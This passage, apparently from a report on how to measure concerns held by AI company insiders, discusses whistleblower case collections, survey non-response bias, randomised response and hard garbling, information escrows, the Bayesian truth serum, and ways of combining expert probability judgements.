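AIWI reports that all six named cases had some effect on the company. However, it counts public scrutiny as an effect, and cases found in public sources have already attracted public attention. The collection would miss an employee who gave up after a complaint went nowhere. Even a real effect doesn't prove that the whistleblower was right, since a company may change a product to end bad publicity. The effects are also uncertain. AIWI lists Kokotajlo's case on its website as one of two that significantly influenced new laws, in his case California's SB 53, but says in its newsletter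 that the direct link is unknown.

Comparing companies by the number of cases would also be a mistake. OpenAI accounts for six of the 16 anonymous cases and xAI for five. This may be because they behave worse than other companies, because more of their staff leak, or because more reporters cover them. The number of sources also varies greatly between cases. One case at xAI rests on the accounts of more than 30 current and former workers, but it counts the same as a case with a single source.

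Some people appear in more than one of these collections, so the numbers of people in each can't simply be added together. Nanda signed "Right to Warn", a 2024 open letter that AIWI treats as part of Kokotajlo's case. He also signed "Pacing the Frontier" and gave Palisade an interview. Kokotajlo is in both AIWI's collection and Palisade's, and Phuong signed the July letter before she warned Palisade's viewers to distrust her. Some AI workers joked to The New York Times that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. A reader who sees a letter, a set of interviews and a file of cases pointing the same way may think that three separate groups of insiders agree, when the groups partly overlap.

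### Two surveys

AIWI has run an anonymous survey of employees at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft AI. A survey like this can reach people who would never sign a letter or appear on camera. Coventry University helped develop it, and the university's ethics board approved it. The core part takes five minutes, and an optional extension takes another ten. The questions cover whether staff know of concerns that someone could raise, what stops people from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels exist for reporting them. As of June 2026, AIWI was promising to publish a report on the results.

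Any anonymous survey of insiders has to keep outsiders from answering without finding out who the insiders are. AIWI uses four checks:

- It recruits through particular channels, which give a first indication of who respondents are and where they work.
- It looks for odd patterns in how people complete the survey and move through it.
- It asks trivial questions that only somebody who works inside these companies should be able to answer.
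- After the survey closes, it removes contradictory answers that suggest bad faith.

These checks would probably stop a casual outsider. They would do less to stop a determined critic or defender of a company who used to work there or has a friend there to supply the answers. The survey is also open to anyone who visits AIWI's website, so some respondents may not have come through the recruitment channels. AIWI does not record internet addresses or use cookies, so it could struggle to notice if one person answered more than once.

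AIWI's privacy promises don't quite match its checks. It advertises "no metadata collection" on its website, but says in its FAQ that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. It may mean only that it records things like timing and nothing that identifies a person. Still, employees with the most to lose are likely to read such statements carefully, and some may decide not to answer.

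AIWI also makes every question optional, including the one about which company the respondent works for. This protects respondents, but if many skip that question, nobody will be able to tell whether all six companies have a problem or only one does. AIWI says it does not compare or rank companies.

In October 2026, the Movchan Agency, a marketing firm, published a survey of AI workers titled *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026). Of those surveyed, 82% said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% said this had happened more than once. When asked why, 42% said they feared an industry blacklist and 40% said they feared losing equity. In the same survey, 72% said they would support a memorandum to pause work on AI capabilities.

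The article's headline is about workers staying silent on safety, but the question covered "safety, capability, or accuracy" concerns. The 82% would therefore include someone who let a colleague exaggerate how well a chatbot summarises e-mails, or an engineer who had raised nine safety concerns but kept quiet about a tenth. Nearly one in four respondents thought their company overstated what its AI could do, a result that got less attention but bears most directly on companies' conduct.

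Marketing agencies often run polls to get press coverage, which gives them a reason to ask questions that produce large numbers, though the answers may still be honest. Unless the agency sampled at random from a known group of workers, and most of those it approached replied, the poll can show only that some AI workers have kept quiet and what reasons they give. It is not good evidence that 82% of the staff at OpenAI or Anthropic have done so, particularly as "AI workers" could include people at any firm that builds AI products.

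### What the people who don't answer could change

Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, 200 of them answer a survey, and 164 of those (82%) say they have stayed silent about a concern. The true share across the company would be 8.2% (164 of 2,000) if the other 1,800 would all have said no, and 98.2% (1,964 of 2,000) if they would all have said yes. Without further assumptions, it could be anywhere between these two figures.

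More generally, if a fraction r of the staff answer and a fraction p of those say yes, the true share lies between rp and rp + (1 − r). The width of the range is 1 − r, the fraction who didn't answer.

| Staff who answer, out of 2,000 | Share of them who say yes | Lowest possible true share | Highest possible true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 82% | 8.2% | 98.2% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 41% | 91% |
| 1,600 | 82% | 65.6% | 85.6% |
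| 1,900 | 82% | 77.9% | 82.9% |

About 1,220 people would have to answer, with 82% of them saying yes, before anyone could be sure that a majority of the company had stayed silent. The usual margin of error, about five percentage points either way for 200 answers, doesn't help here because it assumes that the 200 are a random sample of the staff, which is in doubt.

The extreme cases are unlikely. It would be very odd if 82% of those who answered had stayed silent and none of those who didn't answer had. Narrowing the range mostly requires finding out how much the two groups could plausibly differ.

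Researchers may not know whether 82% is too high or too low, let alone by how much. If people with a grievance are keener to answer, the true share would be at most 82%. That assumption may hold for a question about whether the company is reckless. It is much less safe for a question about staying silent, because someone who was too frightened to speak in a meeting may also be too frightened to fill in a survey. In that case the true share could be above 82%.

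Following up a random sample of the people who didn't answer tells researchers far more than hearing from the same number of extra volunteers. Suppose the researchers choose 100 of the 1,800 at random and try much harder to reach them, for instance with repeated messages from somebody they trust. Ninety reply, and 36 of these say yes. Whatever the other ten would have said, between 36% and 46% of the 100 would answer yes. Adding the original 200 gives a figure for the whole company of between about 41% and 50%, give or take eight or nine points because the 100 might be untypical by chance. However, researchers need to know who hasn't answered, which is difficult in an anonymous survey unless a separate organisation tracks who has replied and never sees the answers.

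A cheaper method is to weight the answers so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the staff. Suppose safety teams make up 10% of the company but half of the 200 respondents, and 96% of safety respondents say yes, against 68% of the others. The raw average is 82%, but the weighted estimate is 70.8%. This method assumes that within each group, the people who answered are like those who didn't, but a safety researcher who ignored the survey may well be happier at work than one who answered it. It also requires respondents to say which team they are in, and the people with the most reason to hide their identity may be the least willing to do that.

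AI Impacts has faced the same problem in its surveys of AI researchers, most of whom don't work at the leading companies. About a tenth of the people it contacted for its December 2024 survey responded, according to Smartmania. Among 1,489 respondents, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similarly severe harm was 10%. With nine in ten people missing, the median for everyone contacted could in principle be anywhere from 0% to 100%. AI Impacts argues that a large bias is unlikely, because its invitations were too vague to attract mainly people worried about extinction, and because the measured differences between respondents and non-respondents are too small to explain the result. These are good reasons to doubt that the true median is near either extreme, but they would be weaker in a survey about misconduct at the respondents' own company, because even a vague invitation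 may frighten someone who has something to report.

### Who is hired and who leaves

Even a survey that every employee answers can mislead, because companies don't hire people at random. In 2023 Conjecture, a London company that works on AI safety, asked its staff how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction. Its founders started the company because they thought the danger was very great, and people who share that view are more likely to apply and to be hired. The staff would largely agree whether or not the founders were right, so their agreement is weak evidence about the danger.

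This applies to a lesser degree to Anthropic, which also attracts people who worry about AI, and perhaps in reverse to companies that attract people who don't. Who a company attracts matters less for facts about conduct. An engineer may have believed AI was dangerous before she joined the company, but she can only have learned on the job that her team skipped a test. Her earlier beliefs could still affect how she interprets what she sees, such as whether she considers a shortened test reckless or a sensible way to save time.

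Departures can bias the results in the opposite direction. A survey of current staff leaves out people who resigned over their employer's conduct, such as Coxon or OpenAI's David Robinson. If ten out of 100 employees think their company is reckless and five of those ten leave, the share who think so falls from 10% to about 5%, even though the company's conduct hasn't changed.

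## Getting honest answers from staff who fear retaliation

Even a survey that reached every current and former employee would record only what they chose to say. An employee who is sure that her company cut a safety test short may still answer "no" when a researcher asks about it, and a colleague who knows nothing about the test may answer "yes" because he wants the government to regulate the company.

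### Reasons to hide or exaggerate a belief

The most obvious reason to keep quiet is money. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage and has since dropped the policy, according to The Information. But anyone who signed before then may have shared Kokotajlo's opinion without ever being able to voice it. Equity still gives staff a reason to be careful, because OpenAI can dismiss most of its employees at will, and Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that dismissed staff could lose large future payouts. In the Movchan Agency's poll, AI workers also gave fear of losing equity as a reason for their silence.

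Employees also have reasons to stay silent that are harder to measure in money. Many people in the industry know one another, so an employee with a reputation for leaking may struggle to find work elsewhere. She may also think that her employer is more careful than its rivals, and that a scandal would only help those rivals. AIWI's *AI Companies* quotes an anonymous respondent to AIWI's survey who expected an official complaint to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Such consequences would be very hard to prove, so a law against retaliation does little to reassure someone who expects them.

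Some staff have reasons to exaggerate instead. A person with a grievance may see bad faith in an honest mistake, and a person who thinks AI could kill everyone may overstate a small lapse to get a regulator's attention.

Concealment and exaggeration can cancel out in a survey's total. Suppose 20 of 100 employees have seen managers skip a required test. If ten of them deny it, and ten of the other 80 falsely claim to have seen it, the result will be the correct 20%, but half of the "yes" answers will be false. Most of the methods below help people report what they would otherwise hide. They do little about exaggeration and may encourage it, since nobody can trace a false accusation to the person who made it.

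### Three dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company suspected them of leaking details of its models' internal designs to an outside researcher. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with the researcher. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, identifies him as Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research.

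OpenAI says it fired the three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising concerns. The three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. He says OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he received no details and nothing in writing. Wang says she was told she was fired for opening an executive's e-mail, through access left over from earlier work. OpenAI replied that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with outside evaluators.

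Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the three had shared and with whom, and gave it until 13 November to answer. A similar dispute followed OpenAI's dismissal of a safety executive in January. She had objected to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Almost nobody can prove that such a dismissal was retaliation, as Sayidali and colleagues observe, and it is just as hard for outsiders to rule retaliation out.

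The effect on other staff may not depend much on who is right. If employees don't know which conversations led to the three dismissals, their safest course is to avoid all such conversations, including those with embedded evaluators. Access to a company's offices is much less useful to an evaluator if the people there are afraid to talk. Koch (2026) points out in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord under which companies promised to work with outside evaluators. Koch founded AIWI and campaigns for whistleblowers, so he has a side in this dispute, but his point about employees' incentive holds even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals.

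### What the companies' reporting policies promise

In November 2025 OpenAI had a public whistleblowing policy and Anthropic did not, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), part of the non-profit's grading of AI companies. In a questionnaire, the institute also asked companies what their policies contained. Z.ai, a Chinese company, declined to answer this part, and the other four gave noticeably different answers.

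| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers safety concerns that break no specific policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Covers misleading statements to outsiders, such as evaluators | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Protects former employees from retaliation | No | Yes | Yes | No answer |
| Sets deadlines for dealing with a report | No | No answer | Yes | No |
| Has contract terms that could limit public disclosure | Yes | No | Yes | No answer |

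These are the companies' own descriptions, and two of the companies have since changed their published policies. Anthropic released a policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. As AIWI notes, the reporting policy does not cover other misconduct, which Anthropic says it handles under policies it had not published. An employee who thought dropping the pause pledge was reckless would have had no breach to report under the reporting policy.

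OpenAI's revised policy, published in January, forbids retaliation against staff who report concerns (OpenAI, 2026). Staff can report anonymously through the Integrity Line, a telephone and web service that has run since April 2024. The policy also confirms that they may go to government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and California's Attorney General. They still may not reveal trade secrets, except where the law protects the disclosure. METR and Redwood are not government agencies, so the right to go to agencies does not clearly protect an employee who reveals trade secrets to them.

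The compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations. Transformer criticised OpenAI's earlier policy for routing complaints through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them. After October, staff may worry about the security team as well, since it examined the three researchers' phones.

Employees also can't tell from a good written policy what happened to the last person who used it. AIWI compared six companies and found that none published results such as the number of reports, how the company resolved them, or how many of the people who complained later left. Some employees may be afraid even to find out what the policy says. A former insider told AIWI that managers were automatically notified when someone took training on the reporting process.

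California's SB 53 protects only a narrow group of employees from retaliation, partly because of late amendments (Winshell, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, 2025). A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies. It was still pending in early November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

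### Why people reported wrongdoing in 30 earlier cases

The best evidence on what moves people to report comes from other industries. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of well-known whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. They used interviews and press reports to record 58 details about each case, covering the person, the wrongdoing and what followed. Many of their results are ranges. The lower figure counts only the clear cases, and the upper one also includes all the unclear cases.

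At least 26 of the 30 people (87%) had a moral motive. At least ten (33%) also bore a grudge, and eight (27%) had a financial motive. Some had more than one motive. A regulator who dismissed everyone with a grudge would have rejected at least a third of these cases.

Whistleblowers like to present themselves as principled. Beri and Baker tried to allow for this by comparing several accounts and looking at colleagues who faced the same choice and stayed silent, but it is still hard to know why someone did something decades ago. More importantly, the sample contains only people whose reports succeeded. If people with grudges make more false accusations, the people who made them wouldn't be on a list of notable whistleblowers. The study therefore cannot show whether motive predicts accuracy.

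The figures on what holds people back have the same problem, because they cover only people who eventually spoke up. Fear of retaliation was present in 43–83% of the cases, doubt that anyone would act in 40–83%, and social pressure in 47–77%. The fears may well have been stronger among people who never spoke up.

The fears were also reasonable. Employers or others retaliated in 57–67% of the cases, 20–30% of the whistleblowers unfairly lost their jobs, and at least four received death threats. Reporting harmed the careers of about half. Only four people sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it. Beri and Baker think the number is low partly because the study covers famous cases, and a named person makes a better news story.

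Half of the whistleblowers first complained inside their organisation, but at least 83% had gone outside it by their final report. If staff feel safe enough to answer, an early survey may therefore reveal problems that they would otherwise take to a journalist a year later.

### Randomised response

The economist Stanley Warner proposed a way to make people feel safe in 1965. His idea was to let chance decide part of each answer, so that nobody could be sure what any one answer meant. A common later version uses a die. A researcher might ask, "Have you seen a manager skip a required safety test?" and give these instructions:

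1. Roll the die where nobody else can see it.
2. If it shows 1, answer "yes", whatever the truth is.
3. If it shows 6, answer "no", whatever the truth is.
4. If it shows any other number, answer truthfully.

Suppose 600 employees take part and 180 of them (30%) say yes. About 100 people will have rolled a 1 and had to say yes, and about 100 will have rolled a 6. That leaves 400 people who answered truthfully. They must have supplied the other 80 "yes" answers, so the true share is about 80 out of 400, or 20%. In general, if the true share is π, the share who say yes is

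1/6 + (2/3)π

The forced answers add a lot of noise. If 600 people answered a direct question honestly, an estimate of 20% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. With the die, the margin is between five and six points, and the researcher would need about three times as many people to reduce it to three. AI companies have thousands of employees, but only a few dozen may know about a particular safety test. With 60 respondents using the die, the margin is about 17 points, so the researcher could hardly distinguish a problem that one person in 20 had seen from one that a third of them had seen.

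The die also doesn't protect people completely. In this example, 56% of those who say yes have seen a skipped test, compared with 5% of those who say no. A manager who obtained the answers couldn't prove anything about a particular person but would know whom to suspect. Employees may realize this and say no even when the die tells them to say yes. If a third of the people who should say yes do this, only 120 "yes" answers remain, and the estimate falls from 20% to 5%.

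Leslie John, George Loewenstein and colleagues found signs of this problem in *When and Why Randomized Response Techniques (Fail to) Elicit the Truth* (2018). In some of their experiments the method produced lower estimates than direct questions, and sometimes impossible negative ones. It did better in a test by Bryn Rosenfeld, Kosuke Imai and Jacob Shapiro, *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions* (2016). They asked people in Mississippi how they had voted in a referendum on abortion, and compared the answers with the official result. Direct questions clearly understated the vote against the measure, and randomised response came much closer. This is unusually good evidence because the true figure was known, but few of these voters would have feared losing their jobs over their answers.

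### Hard garbling

In hard garbling, each person answers the question, and the survey system then changes a random portion of the "no" answers to "yes" and leaves every "yes" unchanged. An employee whose manager finds a "yes" beside her name can claim that she said no and the computer changed it. Because the computer makes the change, the method doesn't rely on respondents to give a false "yes" themselves, which they could refuse to do.

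The idea draws on *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), by the economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel. They consider a manager who breaks the rules and threatens to punish anyone who reports him. If investigators come only when somebody has complained, he knows from their arrival that somebody did. Investigators can weaken his threat by sometimes coming without a complaint, so that he no longer knows whether there is anyone to punish. Their model also shows that a low number of complaints could mean either that the manager behaves well or that his threats work.

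Suppose the system changes one in five "no" answers to "yes". If 120 of 600 employees have seen a skipped test and say so, the system will change about 96 of the other 480 answers, making about 216 "yes" answers, or 36%. The researcher knows how often the system changes a "no", so they can work backwards to the 20% who saw a skipped test. The next table compares the methods, assuming that everyone follows the instructions.

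| | Share recorded as "yes" | Of those recorded as "yes", share who have seen a skipped test | Of those recorded as "no", share who have | Sample needed, relative to a direct question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 20% | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Randomised response | 30% | 56% | 5% | 3.0 |
| Hard garbling, one "no" in five | 36% | 56% | 0% | 2.3 |

Researchers can't score individuals with either indirect method, because they can't tell which recorded answers are real. They can test whether a group's estimate agrees with what an audit later finds, but they can't identify the employees with the best judgement.

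In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Laura Boudreau, Sylvain Chassang, Ada González-Torres and Rachel Heath tested hard garbling with a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. They surveyed workers by telephone about harassment by their managers and randomly chose which workers' answers to garble. When they asked directly, 1.5% of workers reported physical harassment, 1.8% sexual harassment and 9.9% threatening behaviour. With garbling, after correcting for the changed answers, the rates were 290%, 271% and 45% higher, or roughly 5.9%, 6.7% and 14.4%.

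They also tested two other measures, having interviewers build rapport with the worker and not recording which team she belonged to. Neither raised reporting significantly. Workers seem to have trusted a promise of protection less than a method that gave them an excuse. This is discouraging for surveys that rely on friendly assurances and on leaving out identifying details, as most surveys of AI company staff do.

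No independent record of the harassment existed, so the higher figures could include false reports. But workers had little to gain from inventing them, and the simplest explanation is that direct questions missed most of the physical and sexual harassment. Staff at an AI company might respond differently. They would probably understand the statistics better than most people, but they might also suspect that whoever runs the system keeps a copy of their original answers, so somebody they trust more than their employer would have to run the survey.

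### Information escrows

Garbled surveys estimate how common a problem is, but a regulator who wants to stop it needs witnesses who will give details. Many people would be willing to come forward if they knew they weren't the only one. In *Information Escrows* (2012), Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed letting a witness deposit a sealed report with a trusted third party, who passes it on only if a set number of other people deposit reports about the same person or conduct.

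Suppose four engineers know that their company skipped a test. Each has a 5% chance of reporting it alone, but a 30% chance of depositing a report in an escrow, which keeps it sealed until a second person deposits one too. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them reports alone is about 19%, and the chance that at least two make a deposit is about 35%. With only two engineers, the chance is about 10% without the escrow and 9% with it. An escrow therefore works best when many people have seen the same thing, but much AI safety work takes place in small teams. In the clothing factories, Boudreau and colleagues found that victims of harassment were often isolated within their teams. Such victims may wait a long time for a second report.

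A match between reports is also some evidence that they are true, because the witnesses cannot read one another's reports before writing their own. The evidence is much weaker if both witnesses heard the same rumour, so the third party should ask each of them what they saw first-hand.

The best-known escrow is Callisto, which American students use to report sexual assault. Psst, a non-profit, offers something similar to technology workers, including those at AI companies. Its co-founder Amber Scorah wrote the article on the OpenAI dismissals with Koch. Workers can leave information in an encrypted "digital safe", and Psst's lawyers look for others with related concerns. If a company inspects personal phones, the device an employee uses to make the deposit may matter as much as the encryption.

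### The Bayesian truth serum

Protecting staff from retaliation removes one reason to lie, but it doesn't reward them for thinking carefully or telling the truth. Scoring their answers with the Brier score can do that when the answers can be checked. Drazen Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) describes a way to reward honesty when nobody can check the answers.

Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. She then earns points if her own answer turns out to be more common than people predicted:

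score = ln(actual share who gave the answer / average predicted share)

If 30% of staff say they have seen a skipped test, and the geometric mean of staff predictions for that share was 20%, everyone who said yes scores ln(30/20), or about 0.41. If the geometric mean of predictions for "no" was 80%, everyone who said no scores ln(70/80), or about −0.13. Staff earn separate points for accurate predictions, so they have no reason to distort those either.

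This rewards honesty because people's own experience affects what they expect of others. For example, half of all companies might be careful, with 20% of staff having seen a skipped test, and half careless, with 60% having seen one. An employee who has seen one should think it 75% likely that her company is careless, and expect half of her colleagues to have seen one too. An employee who hasn't should expect only a third of her colleagues to have seen one. Each therefore thinks that the others, on average, will underestimate how common her own answer is. If everyone else is honest, both employees can expect to score highest by telling the truth. The first can expect about 0.11 for saying yes and −0.19 for saying no, while the second can expect 0.05 for saying no and −0.28 for saying yes.

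AI company staff may not meet the conditions for the Bayesian truth serum to work. A member of a safety team knows that she sees things most of her colleagues don't, so she has no reason to think her experience is typical. The argument for answering honestly also assumes that the others do, so it fails if she expects frightened colleagues to say no. The points have to be worth something too, and a few dollars won't persuade somebody to risk equity worth millions, so the serum can supplement protection from retaliation but not replace it.

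(The same comparison between actual and predicted answers underlies the "surprisingly popular" rule for choosing a group's answer, which belongs with other methods of combining judgements.)

### What psychologists admitted

Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec used the Bayesian truth serum to ask psychologists about their own misconduct in *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling* (2012). They e-mailed nearly 6,000 academic psychologists in the United States, and about 36% responded. Respondents said whether they had ever engaged in each of ten practices and estimated how many of their colleagues had. The researchers promised to donate to a charity of each respondent's choice, and told one group that the amount would depend on how truthful their answers were, as scored by Prelec's method.

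| Practice | Admitted without the truth incentive | Admitted with it |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to report all of a study's measures | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Reporting an unexpected finding as if they had predicted it | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Stopping data collection early because they had the result they wanted | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

The incentive made little difference to practices that many psychologists thought acceptable. Its relative effect was largest for falsifying data, but so few people admitted to this that the figures are imprecise. The study is a useful precedent for AI companies because it asked insiders about conduct that outsiders could rarely see. Because the researchers paid a charity, they didn't have to send money to people who had just confessed to misconduct. But they had no way to check the confessions, and almost two-thirds of the psychologists didn't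 reply, so the non-response problem remains.

In *Questionable Research Practices Revisited* (2016), Klaus Fiedler and Norbert Schwarz objected to how people interpreted the results. They argued that some questions were ambiguous and could have led people to admit to defensible conduct, such as leaving out a measure that had nothing to do with the finding. They also pointed out that the share of people who have *ever* done something isn't the same as how often it happens. If half of all psychologists have done it once in ten studies, it affects 5% of studies. Fiedler and Schwarz asked German psychologists more precise questions, including how often they did each thing, and found much lower rates.

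The objection applies to AI companies. An alarmingly large share of staff could answer yes to "Have you ever seen your company skip a safety test?" at a company that has run thousands of tests and skipped three. It would be better to name a type of test and a period, and to ask how many times the company skipped that test and whether it ran it later. Even then, several employees may have seen the same incident, so adding up their answers would count it more than once.

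### Confessions to things that never happened

Researchers have often judged indirect methods by whether they produce more admissions than direct questions, assuming that people lie only to look better. Marc Höglinger and Andreas Diekmann showed how this test can mislead in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research* (2017). They tested the crosswise model, a version of randomised response without dice. Respondents read a sensitive question and a harmless one, such as whether their mother was born in the first three months of the year, and say only whether their two answers are the same or different. Since researchers know roughly how many mothers were born in those months, they can estimate how many people would say yes to the sensitive question.

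Höglinger and Diekmann included questions to which almost everyone's true answer was no, such as whether the respondent had ever received a donated organ or had Chagas disease, a tropical infection that is very rare in Europe. The crosswise model produced estimates of about 8% for the organ question and 5% for Chagas disease. Researchers who assumed that higher estimates meant more honest answers would have mistaken these overestimates for an improvement.

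People who misread the instructions or click at random can easily cause this. Suppose nobody at a company has seen a skipped test, and a quarter of the staff have mothers born between January and March. If everyone follows the instructions, 75% will say their two answers are the same. If one person in ten picks an answer at random, that share falls to 72.5%, and the researcher will conclude that 5% of the staff have seen a skipped test. For serious misconduct, which may be rare, the error could be larger than the true figure.

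Hard garbling should be less prone to this, because respondents only answer an ordinary question and the computer does the garbling. Still, the clothing factory result was also a rise in admissions, so the same doubt applies to it, though less strongly. Researchers who survey AI company staff can measure the problem by adding a few questions about things that never happened, such as whether the respondent attended a safety review that the company never held. If 5% appear to say yes to that, then most of an estimated 6% who have seen a skipped test could be false positives too.

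## Combining many judgements into one estimate

Suppose five employees estimate the chance that their company skipped a required safety test, and they answer 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 90%. A board member who wants one figure needs an aggregation method, which is a rule for combining many judgements into a single estimate. Four common methods would give her estimates ranging from 30% to 38%.

### Averages, medians and odds

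| Rule | What the board member does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Adds the five answers and divides by five | 38% |
| Median | Takes the middle answer | 30% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Converts the answers to odds, multiplies them, takes the fifth root and converts back | 37% |
| The same, extremised | Multiplies the log-odds of that 37% by 1.5 | 31% |

The odds of a claim with probability p are p/(1 − p), so 10% becomes 1/9 and 90% becomes 9. Multiplying the five odds gives about 0.071. The fifth root is 0.59, which corresponds to a probability of 37%. The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the odds, here −0.53. Multiplying it by 1.5 gives −0.79, which corresponds to a probability of 31%. Forecasters call this step extremising because it moves the estimate away from 50%.

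*Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019), a review of methods for combining predictions, traces the use of the mean back to the statistician Francis Galton. The mean is a sensible choice when the board member doesn't know which employee is right, because its Brier score is never worse than the average of the five employees' scores. If the company did skip the test, the employees' scores average 0.462 and the mean's score is 0.384. If it didn't, the figures are 0.222 and 0.144. The best-informed employee may still do much better than the mean.

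The median suits a group that may include someone careless or malicious. Suppose five employees give estimates with a median of 30%, and one of them says 90%. If she had said 100% to damage a manager, the median would still be 30%. But if she said 90% because she works in the test laboratory and saw the machines standing idle, the median discards the most useful of the five answers.

The geometric mean of odds gives much more weight to near-certainty than the mean does. If the employee who said 90% had said 99.9% instead, the mean would rise only from 38% to 40%, but the geometric mean of odds would rise from 37% to 60%. If she had said 100%, it would be 100% whatever the others thought. Anyone who uses this rule should therefore cap the answers, for instance at 1% and 99%. Unlike the mean, the geometric mean of odds gives the same result whether new evidence is taken into account before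 or after the answers are combined. If all five employees later see the same new document and revise their odds correctly, the board member can either combine their revised answers or revise her earlier combined estimate in the same way.

Extremising, or moving a combined estimate further from 50%, is justified when people hold different pieces of evidence, as Jonathan Baron, Barbara Mellers and colleagues argue in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014). Suppose two engineers each start at 50% and reach 80% for separate reasons, one from a test log and the other from a conversation with a manager. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 4, so together they support odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. If both engineers had reached 80% by reading the same memo, the correct combined estimate would stay at 80%.

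The result also depends heavily on the choice of 50% as the starting point. If companies skip such tests only 5% of the time, a group estimate of 37% means the employees have found a lot of evidence of skipping. Extremising should then move the estimate further from 5%, and the same factor of 1.5 gives 66% instead of 31%. Researchers usually choose the factor by checking what would have worked on past questions, but there is no record of past estimates by AI company staff to check against.

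### Weighting people by their record

All these rules treat the five employees alike. Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to people who do well on test questions. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, describes how it works:

1. Each expert answers test questions about quantities that the researcher knows and the expert doesn't. For each one she gives a low figure, a middle figure and a high figure, so that she sees a 5% chance that the truth is below the low one, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the high one.
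2. The researcher counts how many true values fall below the low figure, between the low and middle figures, between the middle and high figures, and above the high figure. For a perfectly calibrated expert the long-run shares are 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.
3. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, get counts at least as far from those shares.
4. The information score measures how concentrated the expert's answers are, compared with spreading the probability evenly over a range wide enough to hold every expert's figures and the true value.
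5. The expert's weight is proportional to the two scores multiplied together. Anyone whose calibration score falls below a cut-off gets no weight, and the researcher picks the cut-off that gives the combined estimate the best score on the test questions.

Suppose Dora and Erik each answer 20 test questions with a low and a high figure. 17 of the true values fall within Dora's ranges, two fall below and one falls above, so her calibration score is about 0.83. Only 12 fall within Erik's ranges, with four below and four above, so his score is about 0.006. Even if Erik's ranges are narrow enough to give him twice Dora's information score, she gets about 70 times his weight. If the cut-off for calibration scores is 0.05, Erik gets no weight.

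Experts are often poorly calibrated. Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate in 33 studies that used the classical model between 2006 and March 2015. This suggests that a board member should be wary of giving anyone's probabilities full weight just because of their job title.

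In an earlier set of 45 studies, Cooke and Louis Goossens compared performance weights, equal weights and the best expert alone. Performance weights beat equal weights in 44 studies and came first of the three in 27. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that Cooke and Goossens judged the results by the model's own scores, on the same questions that had set the weights. This favours performance weights, because they give more weight to experts who did well on those questions.

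A fair test needs questions that were not used to set the weights. The true values of the quantities a study sets out to estimate are seldom known, so Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, split the test questions. They set the weights on 80% of the questions and scored the result on the rest, for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights on the held-out questions in 26 of 33 studies, down from 32 when the same questions were used to set the weights and score the result. Performance weights did better overall because they were much more informative, although equal weights were better calibrated. A regulator who mostly fears a confident wrong answer might therefore still prefer equal weights.

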